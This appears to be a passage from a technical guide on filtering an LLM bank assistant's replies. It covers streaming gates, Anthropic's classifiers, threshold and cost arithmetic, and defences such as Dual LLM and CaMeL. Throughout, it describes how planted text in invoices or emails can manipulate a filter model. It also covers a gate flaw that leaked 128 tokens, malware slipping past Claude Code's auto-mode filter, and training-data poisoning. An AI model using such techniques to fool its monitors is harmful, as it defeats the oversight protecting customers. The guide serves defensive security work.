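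Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes both methods. By default, Azure buffers the text and releases it in checked chunks. In "Asynchronous Filter" mode, it sends each token immediately and guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, about three times as many as in the example above. Microsoft strongly recommends that customers' applications read the safety reports as they arrive and redact text where necessary.

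In November 2023, customers had to apply for Microsoft's approval to use this mode. It is now available to all customers, who only need permission to change their own filter settings. Microsoft suggests the mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. It recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, so the bank should keep that setting.

AWS offers the same choice for Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the information has already been sent.

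Developers may still switch to streaming because the first text appears sooner. In NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o, it took 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The filter was set to check chunks of 200 tokens, with an option called "stream_first" turned on. The option's name suggests that text is sent before it is checked, as does the timing, because otherwise the model would have had to generate a whole chunk and the filter would have had to check it in about half a second. The test therefore probably doesn't show how quickly text appears when the check comes first.

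*Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the AI SDK developer toolkit, suggests switching to the asynchronous filter if Azure's streaming is slow, a solution that came from users. A developer at the bank who followed this advice would speed up the chat but also remove the check before release. Only the security team should be able to change this setting.

### How Anthropic's classifier follows an answer from the beginning

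The output classifier that Anthropic described in 2025 estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete output will be harmful. This lets it catch a harmful answer whose parts are each harmless, which a filter that judged each block separately would miss. Sharma and colleagues modified a language model to output a number for the text so far, which the sigmoid function converts into that probability. If the probability exceeds a threshold at any token, the system stops the answer.

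Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the probabilities after five successive tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.30, 0.64 and 0.20. The system stops at the fourth token, and the fifth makes no difference because the customer never sees it. What matters is the highest probability so far:

m_t = max(p_1, p_2, …, p_t)

The training reflects this. Each example has one label for the whole output, and the classifier learns to predict that label at every token. At first, the training uses each token's own probability, p_t, so that every position contributes to the learning. It then shifts gradually to m_t by using the mixture

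(1 − ω)·p_t + ω·m_t

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of the training. Using m_t from the start could make the training unstable, because only the position with the highest probability would affect the weights.

The classifier stores its intermediate results, so it can process each new token without rereading the whole answer. *PGuard* (2026) similarly separates reading from reporting. Its classifier can save computation by reporting a score only once every few tokens, but in some versions it still updates its internal state at every token, so each score reflects all the text so far.

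In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a filter, StreamGuard, to predict from the beginning of an answer how harmful its continuations would be on average. For each beginning, they had four models write four continuations each, then averaged a judge's harm scores for the 16 results. Averaging avoids marking an innocent opening such as "The" as harmful just because one answer ended badly. Of 813 unsafe answers, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% in time and 2.5% too late, and missed 4.9%. "In time" meant by the end of the sentence in which the harm began, so a user could still have read most of that sentence if the system showed text before checking it.

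*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) checks every token before releasing it, using signals from several of the first model's layers. A bank that rents its first model usually can't see those layers. It can instead use an external filter that checks blocks of 40 tokens, and most customers would hardly notice the 0.65-second delay.

### The 128-token flaw

Even a good streaming classifier lets harmful text through if the gate reacts late. Before publishing its work on these classifiers in 2025, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a model guarded by an early version. One participant's report appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the harmful content, but an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

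That is about 95 words, or 1.6 seconds of text at 80 tokens a second. Testers who looked only at the verdicts would have counted these answers as successes for the classifier. Sharma and colleagues conclude that testers need to examine the deployment software as well as the classifier.

The bank should therefore measure what reaches the customer. It can set up a test customer, make the first model's software produce replies containing an invented account number that the filter always flags, and count the characters that reach the test customer's inbox or chat window. If the check runs before release, no part of the flagged block should arrive.

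The bank should also break the filter on purpose. *ARACDE* (2026) describes such a test for a database that sends a request to an outside program for a second decision when its own rules deny access. The researchers disrupted the connection between the two in various ways, and access stayed denied every time. The bank could switch off its filter, delay the verdicts, cut them off partway, or return a verdict for a different reply, and confirm each time that the gate sends nothing. It should repeat these tests after any change to the software between the first model and the customer, including the streaming settings.

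## Keeping the second model from being manipulated

A gate that works perfectly still sends out a bad reply if the filter labels it "safe", so anyone who can influence that label doesn't need to tamper with the gate. An email may be enough to influence the label, because the filter is a language model that reads text from strangers.

### How a stranger's text reaches the filter

The fraudster's invoice can reach the filter in four steps:

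1. The fraudster sends the invoice to the customer, who forwards it to the bank.
2. The bank's software copies the invoice into the first model's prompt.
3. The first model writes a reply that repeats some of the invoice's text.
4. The gate sends the reply to the filter, so the fraudster's words end up in the filter's prompt, next to the bank's policy.

This can happen even if the fraudster hasn't taken over the first model. As with the rewriter, a good reply that quotes the invoice as a warning is enough. If the bank also shows the filter the original email and its attachments, the filter receives the instructions directly, even if the first model's reply doesn't quote them.

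In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023), the software developer who named prompt injection, warned that in any system that feeds one model's output to another, planted text, if clever enough, could make the first model repeat it, perhaps in altered form, for the next model to read.

The filter can't reliably tell the bank's policy from the fraudster's text because, like the first model, it has no firm boundary between instructions and data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) attributes this to the fact that a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Zhou and colleagues identify five trust boundaries in model services, and the one inside the prompt is the only one that current models have no means of enforcing.

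David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that somebody with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, since they probably can't prevent them all. The filter's only permission is to let a reply through, which is what the fraudster needs it to do.

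Moving the filter to another company's servers changes none of the four steps. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, by the browser maker Brave, reports tests of two products in 2026. Planted text steered both a cloud service that browses the web and an autocomplete program that runs entirely on the user's Mac. The damage was greater in the cloud service because it could act on its own, not because it ran remotely. The Mac program could only suggest words.

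### Choosing what the filter sees

The filter has to read the reply, but the bank can choose what else to show it. Extra context helps the filter recognise bad replies, but any text in it from strangers gives them another chance to influence the filter. The table compares the main options.

| What the filter sees | What it can judge | What strangers can write |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | Whether the text is harmful in itself, like a forged payslip | Anything the first model repeats |
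| The reply and the input | Whether the reply is harmful as an answer to that email | The email and attachments, and anything the first model repeats |
| The reply and facts from the bank's records | Whether the recipient owns the account and the telephone number is the bank's | Anything the first model repeats |
| The customer's message and a structured description of an action | Whether the customer asked for the action | The message, if the sender is an impostor, and perhaps some values in the description |

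An *exchange classifier* judges an output together with its input. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's earlier separate input and output filters could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. They replaced both filters with one exchange classifier, which assesses the question first and then checks the answer in batches as the first model writes it.

Human testers tried to break each system with a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as complete as those from a model without safeguards.

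| | Separate input and output filters | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4, found in 27 hours on average | 1, found in 100 hours |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the other system's, but the counts are very small. If the two systems were equally easy to break and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random among the 921,000 queries, two or fewer would fall among the exchange classifier's queries about 25% of the time. The real uncertainty is even greater, because a tester may send thousands of related queries while developing one attack.

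Anthropic's next system also used exchange classifiers and had almost the same rate as the previous one, with five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. Together, the two systems had seven in 795,000. If they were no better than the separate filters, a result this good would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The combined result makes a real improvement more likely, but the later system used newer classifiers and its testers faced different questions.

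The guarded models also differed, since the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4 and the separate filters protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. The filters' sizes may matter more. The exchange classifier judged answers with a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, which is larger than the older output filter, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

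Even so, the comparison suggests that giving a classifier context can be worth the added risk of manipulation. The exchange classifier processed the attackers' questions along with the answers, and still performed at least as well as the older pair.

The bank should show the filter the customer's message but leave out the attachments, because its two kinds of attacker write different parts of the input. Someone who wants a forged payslip asks for it in the email, and reading that email helps the filter understand the reply. The fraudster wrote only the attached invoice, and a filter that has the bank's real telephone number can recognise the false one in the reply without reading the invoice.

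This does let a dishonest customer hide a request in an attachment. To catch this, the bank could run a separate check that includes the attachments and block the reply if either check flags a problem, though this would cause more false alarms.

### Withholding untrusted text

Google keeps unfiltered web pages from the model that checks the actions of Chrome's assistant, which can click and type on websites for the user. Parker (2025) describes the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. A planning model reads web pages and proposes an action, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The Critic sees only metadata that briefly describes the action. If it rejects the action, the planning model gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

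Suppose the user wants to buy a T-shirt, but planted text on the shop's page leads the planning model to open the user's email. The Critic can reject this action without reading the page, because opening an email account has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt. Parker says that the Critic has less context than the planning model but also a simpler task. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same restriction to metadata, so Google seems to have kept the design.

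The bank could use a similar check for address changes. The filter would see the customer's message and a record containing the customer number, the type of action and the new address. The first model fills in this record after reading text from strangers, so a free-text field, such as one for the reason for the change, would let the fraudster write to the filter. Code should remove such fields and accept an address only if it matches an entry in a postal database.

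NCC Group, a security company, recommends a general version of this rule. Ordinary code should convert data to a safe type, such as a whole number or an item from a fixed list, before the data passes from a model that reads untrusted text to a trusted model. The code must do the conversion itself, because a manipulated model could label any text as safe.

The Brave browser has an "alignment checker" that sees the user's request and the first model's response, but no raw web content. Brave says this reduces the risk of manipulation but doesn't eliminate it, because a web page can influence the first model's response so that it attacks the checker. A full response gives the page more opportunity to do this than Chrome's metadata does.

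Google's two accounts don't include figures on how many bad actions the Critic stops. Anthropic has published figures for a similar filter in Claude Code, a programming assistant that can run commands on the user's computer. In its "auto mode", a filter model approves or blocks many of these commands in place of the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that sees the user's messages and the commands, but not the files and web pages Claude has read or Claude's own explanations. Leaving out the files and pages keeps planted instructions away from the filter. Leaving out the explanations prevents Claude from influencing the verdict with a plausible but false justification, such as a claim that the user has already approved the command. Similarly, the bank's filter should get confirmation of a customer's identity from the bank's login system, not from the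 first model.

Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others. When the filter also received Claude's explanations and the material Claude had read, it did worse on real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked commands users had plainly requested.

The chosen version missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The filter also can't determine where some values came from. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the command gives a job number, the filter can't distinguish a number Claude looked up from one it invented.

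Some of the missing context can come from trusted software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then improved the filter, mainly by giving it rules for handling data and facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved filter caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The bank's account records and telephone list are the same kind of context, because software can look them up without asking either model.

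Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average, which is less than one in 720, so there were almost no successful attacks for the filter to prevent. The results are more informative for OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a review of Codex's actions and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of about 69%. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, and OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by the time the results appeared.

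Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got malware past auto mode's filter, and that in a few runs the filter then blocked Claude's attempt to stop the malware.

### Protecting the filter itself

The filter should have no tools, because it can return a label without them. If the label depends on who owns an account, ordinary code can look this up. The code should add only the relevant fact to the prompt, such as "the recipient owns this account", instead of the whole customer record. Passwords and secret keys should never appear in the prompt. NCC Group similarly recommends that any model that reads untrusted text have no access to sensitive functions, and preferably no access to any functions.

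The filter should also have no memory, so that text in one reply can't affect the verdict on the next. For the same reason, the bank shouldn't put several replies in one prompt to save money. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests this separation for an assistant that searches files for invoices. A separate model call examines each file and returns only yes or no, so planted text in one file can't change how the assistant treats the others.

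However, a filter without memory can't detect repeated attempts, so ordinary code can count them instead. David C recommends logging failed attempts, since attackers will probably have to refine their methods before they succeed. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The bank could similarly send all of a customer's emails to staff after three blocked replies. It also shouldn't tell the first model why the filter blocked a reply, because a model manipulated by a fraudster could use the explanation to write a reply that passes.

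A fixed output format limits the damage further, because a manipulated filter that returns only a label can't write to the customer, whereas a manipulated rewriter could. Willison's rules for untrusted text make a similar exception, allowing a model that has read such text to pass a result to a trusted model if code can verify that the result is one of a fixed set of categories. The label or category can still be wrong in both cases.

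The bank can also mark the reply as data by having its code place the reply between two markers and instructing the filter to treat everything between them as material to judge. The markers should contain a new random number each time. Otherwise, a fraudster who learned what they looked like could write a false closing marker into the invoice. David C cites Microsoft research that found that marking data makes prompt injection harder. But the markers are only tokens in the prompt, and the model can still follow instructions between them.

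Training the filter to classify text probably helps too. A general assistant is trained to follow instructions, while a filter trained only to produce labels should be less likely to follow them. The bank can include training examples in which the reply contains planted instructions but is labeled correctly as a whole. Some should be good replies that quote the instructions as a warning, or the filter may learn to flag every warning about fraud.

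A filter that never follows instructions can still make mistakes when someone carefully alters its input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that researchers have worked on this problem in image recognition for more than a decade without solving it. A list of forbidden phrases can't replace training, because attackers can rephrase a sentence in more ways than a list can cover.

Someone who can change the filter's training data doesn't need to fool the filter with each reply. Zhou and colleagues list people who upload training examples and suppliers who provide data or model files as possible attackers. The bank's customers can also influence the training data without uploading anything. If the bank's software automatically added every released reply to the training set as "safe", each successful attack would train the filter to accept similar replies. Staff should therefore check the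 labels, particularly on replies that quote outside material.

The filter's policy needs similar protection. In Claude Code, Anthropic writes the fixed part of the filter's instructions, and users can change only the sections that define what to trust, block and allow. According to Hightower, who writes a newsletter on AI engineering, Claude Code also ignores an instruction to turn on auto mode if it comes from a project's settings files, so a programmer who downloads a stranger's project doesn't let the stranger choose who approves commands. The bank should keep its policy where only the security team can change it, and require a second person's approval for each change. These controls protect the policy from outsiders, but two people can still approve a badly written one.

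### Limits that don't depend on a model

David C recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards, which are fixed rules in ordinary code, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Without such rules, a prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to all the model's tools. He cites an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista for the principle that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

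At the bank, the assistant should therefore be able to open only the customer's own records while it handles that customer's email. Then, even if planted text has misled both models, the assistant can't look up a neighbour's balance and include it in the reply.

The rule doesn't stop the fraudster's telephone number, which comes from the invoice. Code can catch it by comparing every telephone number in the reply with the bank's own list and blocking any that isn't there. This check will also block some good replies that quote the false number as a warning, and it may miss a number written out in words, though the filter can catch some of those. Chrome uses a comparable rule for web addresses written by its assistant, restricting them in code to known public addresses because an address could carry private information to whoever runs the site.

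Some security specialists would leave out the filter. NCC Group says developers should never use LLMs to validate the output of other LLMs, because attackers can manipulate both. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure in application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. After Anthropic announced auto mode in March 2026, Willison wrote that he trusted fixed limits on files and network connections far more.

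This is a good argument against relying on a filter alone. But fixed rules can't judge whether a paragraph about a dead customer's account is misleading. In the earlier example, planted instructions succeeded about once every five days. A filter that stopped nine in ten of these would reduce this to about once every seven weeks, at least until attackers adapted to it. That would still be far too often if each success could empty an account. But the filter would be well worth having if code already protected the accounts and telephone numbers, so that a success meant only a misleading sentence.

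Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take a position between these views. They say filters make attacks harder, because an attacker has to deceive both the first model and the filter, but can't be guaranteed to stop every attack. Filters add less difficulty if the two models share weaknesses.

Attackers who adapt to a particular filter have defeated many published filters. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts eventually found universal jailbreaks even for their two-stage system.

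In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful request. They constructed these models for the proof, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary filters fail. They also prove a related result for output filters, including some more powerful than the first model, but it concerns cases where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. A bank that checks a telephone number in an answer against its own list doesn't have that difficulty.

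### Limiting what planted text can cause

Since no filter catches everything, developers can also design the system so that planted text has little effect when it gets through. In a 2023 article, Willison proposed the *dual-model pattern*, which he calls "Dual LLM". A privileged model can use tools, and a separate quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. Ordinary code, called the controller, carries out their requests and keeps the untrusted text away from the privileged model.

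Suppose the bank's assistant can prepare payments, and a customer writes, "Please pay the attached invoice." The system would work like this:

1. The controller stores the attachment under the name $INVOICE and gives the privileged model only the customer's message.
2. The privileged model asks for the payee's account number from $INVOICE.
3. The controller has the quarantined model read the invoice, and stores its answer as $ACCOUNT.
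4. The privileged model requests a payment to $ACCOUNT, and the controller fills in the number.

Text planted in the invoice can't instruct the privileged model to change the customer's address or make a second payment, because that model's input indicates that an account number exists but never includes what the quarantined model wrote. The quarantined model reads material for the privileged model and doesn't judge its output, so it isn't a second-stage filter. But both designs allow for a wrong answer from a model that reads untrusted text, and they limit the effects of that answer.

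The pattern depends on the customer's own message being trustworthy. Willison warned that it fails if users paste untrusted text into their requests. The bank also faces the risk that someone has taken over the customer's email account.

A more basic weakness is that the account number still comes from the invoice. If the invoice is false, or planted text makes the quarantined model return another number, the money goes to the fraudster. Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this kind of flaw in 2025 and proposed a system called CaMeL to address it. Willison welcomed the correction and called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that was said to offer strong guarantees, though he admitted he liked it partly because it built on his own work.

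CaMeL has the privileged model turn the user's request into a short program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For the customer's payment, it might look like this:

```
invoice = get_attachment(email)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the payee's account number", invoice)
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice)
make_payment(account, amount)
```

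A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Here it would record that `account` and `amount` both came from `invoice`, which a stranger may have written. Before each step, it checks the bank's rules for values from that source. One rule might require the customer's confirmation before paying anyone she hasn't paid before. Planted text could change the account number, but it couldn't add a line to the program or remove the record of where the number came from.

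This arrangement can also protect privacy. Finding an account number is easier than planning a task, so a small quarantined model could run on the bank's own machines. A remote privileged model would then receive the customer's request but not the invoice.

CaMeL is only as good as its rules, which somebody has to write and update. It can also ask users for confirmation so often that they stop paying attention. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it, whereas auto mode's filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, a bank shouldn't rely on its customers to examine dozens of requests. It should ask for confirmation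 rarely, in its own app, and show the payee and amount taken directly from the payment order, not from a model's summary.

Both designs restrict a model's actions much better than they restrict its text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. If the assistant fixes its plan before it reads the calendar, planted text in an appointment can't add another email or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's contents. At the bank, a quarantined model that summarised the fraudster's invoice could include his telephone number, and the controller would put the summary into the reply without the privileged model reading it. The finished reply still has to pass the telephone-list check and the filter.

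## Setting thresholds, counting the cost and testing

The *threshold* is the score at which the filter blocks a reply. Lowering it raises the filter's *recall*, the share of bad replies that it catches, but also raises the false positive rate.

### What a threshold trades

Suppose 100 of the bank's 100,000 daily replies are bad, and the filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The gate then blocks 95 bad replies and about 500 good ones, so only 16% of the blocks are right. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would block about 50 good replies, and 66% of the blocks would be right. The general formula for this percentage, the filter's *precision*, is

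precision = b·R / (b·R + (1 − b)·F)

where b is the share of replies that are bad, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate. Good replies outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so precision depends mostly on F. Even perfect recall would raise the 16% only to 17%.

The bank can't get from 0.5% to 0.05% just by raising the threshold, because that would also lower recall. The table uses invented figures to show how one filter might behave at three thresholds, assuming staff spend one minute on each blocked reply.

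| Threshold | Bad replies caught | Good replies blocked | Blocks that are right | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98 | 2,000 | 5% | 35 hours |
| 0.5 | 95 | 500 | 16% | 10 hours |
| 0.8 | 80 | 50 | 62% | 2 hours |

A precision of 16% may still be good value. If an hour of staff time costs $30, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 costs about $230 a day and catches 15 more bad replies, or roughly $15 each. A leaked account balance surely costs the bank more than that. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 costs about $750 for three more bad replies, or $250 each, which is harder to justify for minor errors but worth paying to stop a reply that contains a fraudster's telephone number. The bank could therefore use a lower threshold for replies that contain account or contact details. However, staff may stop reading carefully if 19 of every 20 blocked replies turn out to be fine.

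A score of 0.99 doesn't mean that a reply has a 99% chance of being bad. Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and the formula that turns its score into a probability assumes that the two are equally common. At the bank, the odds need a correction:

real odds = odds from the score × b / (1 − b)

A score of 0.99 gives odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1/999 gives about 0.1 to 1, or a 9% chance that the reply is bad. The order of the scores is still useful, but the bank has to use its own replies to work out where to set the threshold.

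### Setting the threshold on real replies

The default threshold of 0.5 can be badly wrong. Lek and colleagues measured filters by their F1 at 0.5 and by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a filter ranks bad texts above good ones across all thresholds. On one collection of responses, the smallest ShieldGemma scored 90.9 out of 100 for ranking but only 26.2 for F1, apparently because it ranked most of the bad responses near the top but gave too many of them scores below 0.5. An operator who looked only at F1 would have rejected a filter that mainly needed a different threshold.

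To set the thresholds for Anthropic's 2025 input and output filters, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary multi-turn conversations, and at most 5 points on a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They could also flag at most 5% of ordinary single questions.

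The bank can do the same with its staff's time as the limit:

1. Staff label a random sample of real replies and a separate collection of bad ones.
2. The filter scores all of them.
3. The bank works out how many good replies a day its staff can afford to check, and finds the lowest threshold that stays within this number.
4. It measures recall at that threshold on bad replies that nobody used to train the filter or choose the threshold.

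The samples have to be large. If a filter flags none of 300 good replies, its true false positive rate could be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000 blocked replies a day at the bank. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.05%, the bank needs to test about 6,000 good replies with no false alarms. Recall is also uncertain when bad replies are scarce. A filter that catches 95 of 100 bad replies could have a true recall between 89% and 98%.

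### What independent comparisons show

Published comparisons can help the bank decide which filters to try. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares guard models and general models on the same texts:

| Filter | Acceptable texts wrongly flagged | Bad texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
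| General models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

The first three rows seem to reflect a single trade-off, in which fewer misses come with more false alarms. Aegis had more of both than WildGuard, so the bank would have little reason to replace WildGuard with Aegis, whatever its priorities. The general models did badly on average, though some of them may have done well.

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 filters from 17 developers and also measured speed and price. None of the researchers sells filters, which is unusual in this field. To test output filters, they used 1,000 harmful exchanges and 300 harmless ones. Five filters had the highest detection rates, and the differences in detection between them were too small to be statistically significant:

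| Filter | Type | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Time per check | Price per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard model | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard model | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $0.243 |

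The researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label as harmful. The prices are for checking one text at a time. When Qwen3Guard processed many texts together, its price fell to about one cent per 1,000 texts.

At these prices, the bank would pay between $1.40 and $95 a day to check 100,000 replies, so false alarms may well cost more than the model. Ministral is the cheapest filter in the table, but if it flagged 6.9% of the bank's good replies, staff would need about 115 hours a day to check them, which would cost roughly $3,450. Using gpt-oss-120b would cost $9 more a day for computing, but at a false positive rate of 0.2%, staff would need a little over three hours a day to check its false alarms.

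The median guard model moderated content about five times faster than the median general model. Part of this difference arose because most of the general models ran on remote servers, while the timings for local filters excluded network time. Among remote filters, guard models were still about three times faster.

The false positive rates in this comparison are probably lower than they would be on real traffic. The researchers left out borderline cases, and 300 harmless outputs are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.05%. A filter's false positive rate also depends on the kind of text it checks. Lek and colleagues tested the same size of Qwen3Guard on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, and it handled only 80% correctly. The bank's replies about fraud, stolen cards and dead customers also contain many alarming words.

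Results on one task are also a poor guide to results on another. Waibl and colleagues tested filters that check inputs for jailbreaks, and every dedicated detector flagged more than 25% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. One of them, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. For prompt injection, a small detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models' instructions covered harm but didn't mention injection, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

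None of these tests checks whether the recipient of a balance owns the account. The bank can use them to shortlist filter models, but it has to choose among those models by testing them on its own replies.

### Cascades

A *cascade* uses a cheap filter to check everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The average cost of a check is

c1 + f·c2

where c1 and c2 are the costs of the two filters and f is the share of cases that the first passes on. In one of Anthropic's systems, the first filter cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c1 is 1 and c2 is 3, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, compared with 3 for running the second filter on everything. The first filter makes up 1/1.3, or 77%, of the total, which is also the figure that Cunningham and colleagues report. Making the second filter cheaper would therefore save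 very little, while halving the cost of the first would save 38%.

A bad reply that the first filter clears never reaches the second, so the recalls multiply:

R = R1 × R2

Here R2 is the second filter's recall on the bad replies it receives. If the first filter catches 90% of bad replies and the second catches 95% of those passed to it, the cascade catches 85.5%, which is worse than either filter's rate. The first filter therefore needs a low threshold, which is acceptable because a false alarm only triggers a second check. Anthropic set its first filter's threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks its testers had tried.

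False positive rates multiply in the same way, so a cascade can reduce the bank's false alarms. Suppose the bank lowers its own filter's threshold to 0.3, where the filter catches 98 bad replies and flags 2,000 good ones. The bank sends all the flagged replies to a more capable model, which flags 97% of the bad ones and 2.5% of the good ones. The cascade then catches 95 bad replies and blocks 50 good ones. This is the same recall as the first filter had at a threshold of 0.5, with a tenth of the false alarms.

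At the prices for Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2, the cascade would cost about $10.60 a day, including $2 for the second model, and would save staff seven and a half hours. Most customers would wait 0.13 seconds for the check, and the 2% whose replies needed both models would wait about 1.25 seconds. The least reliable figure in this calculation is the second model's false positive rate of 2.5%. The only good replies that model checks are those the first has flagged, so its false positive rate on them will be higher than on ordinary replies. The bank has to measure that rate on replies the first model has flagged.

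### What Anthropic's filters cost

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested two filters that were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. They estimated that the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from the company's chat site, or about 19 more refusals.

The 2026 paper compares four systems, with the computation of the older pair of filters set at 100:

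| System | Relative computation | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and an external classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop from 150 to 27.8 is a factor of 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of 3 to a newer, better optimised second classifier, so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8. An operator who adds a first filter to an existing system therefore shouldn't expect savings of 80%.

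The last system saves more because its first filter is a linear probe, which makes c1 nearly zero. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The total is then 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about an eighth of the previous cascade's 1.3, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Anthropic reports.

Anthropic's headline 40-fold cost reduction is measured against the exchange classifier, the most expensive system in the table. Against the older pair of filters, the reduction is about 29-fold. If that pair added roughly 24% to the cost of running the first model, as the 2025 filters did, the newest system adds a little under 1%. This estimate is rough because the older pair in the table differs from the 2025 pair.

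The newest system's refusal rate comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a filter classifies real traffic but blocks nothing. Over a month from December 1, 2025, the filter flagged 0.05% of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations it checked. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but its rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the cascade and the probe can explain little of the improvement. The two systems in the middle of the table also refused slightly less than the newest system.

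The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false positive rate must be lower. The bank shouldn't expect to match that rate, because very few ordinary conversations resemble a request for help with a weapon, whereas a reply that leaks a balance looks almost exactly like the thousands that correctly state one.

### Testing the models separately and together

The bank should first test the two models separately, the filter on labelled replies and the first model on difficult emails. Because their failures may be correlated, the bank should then test them together, by having the filter judge bad replies that the first model wrote.

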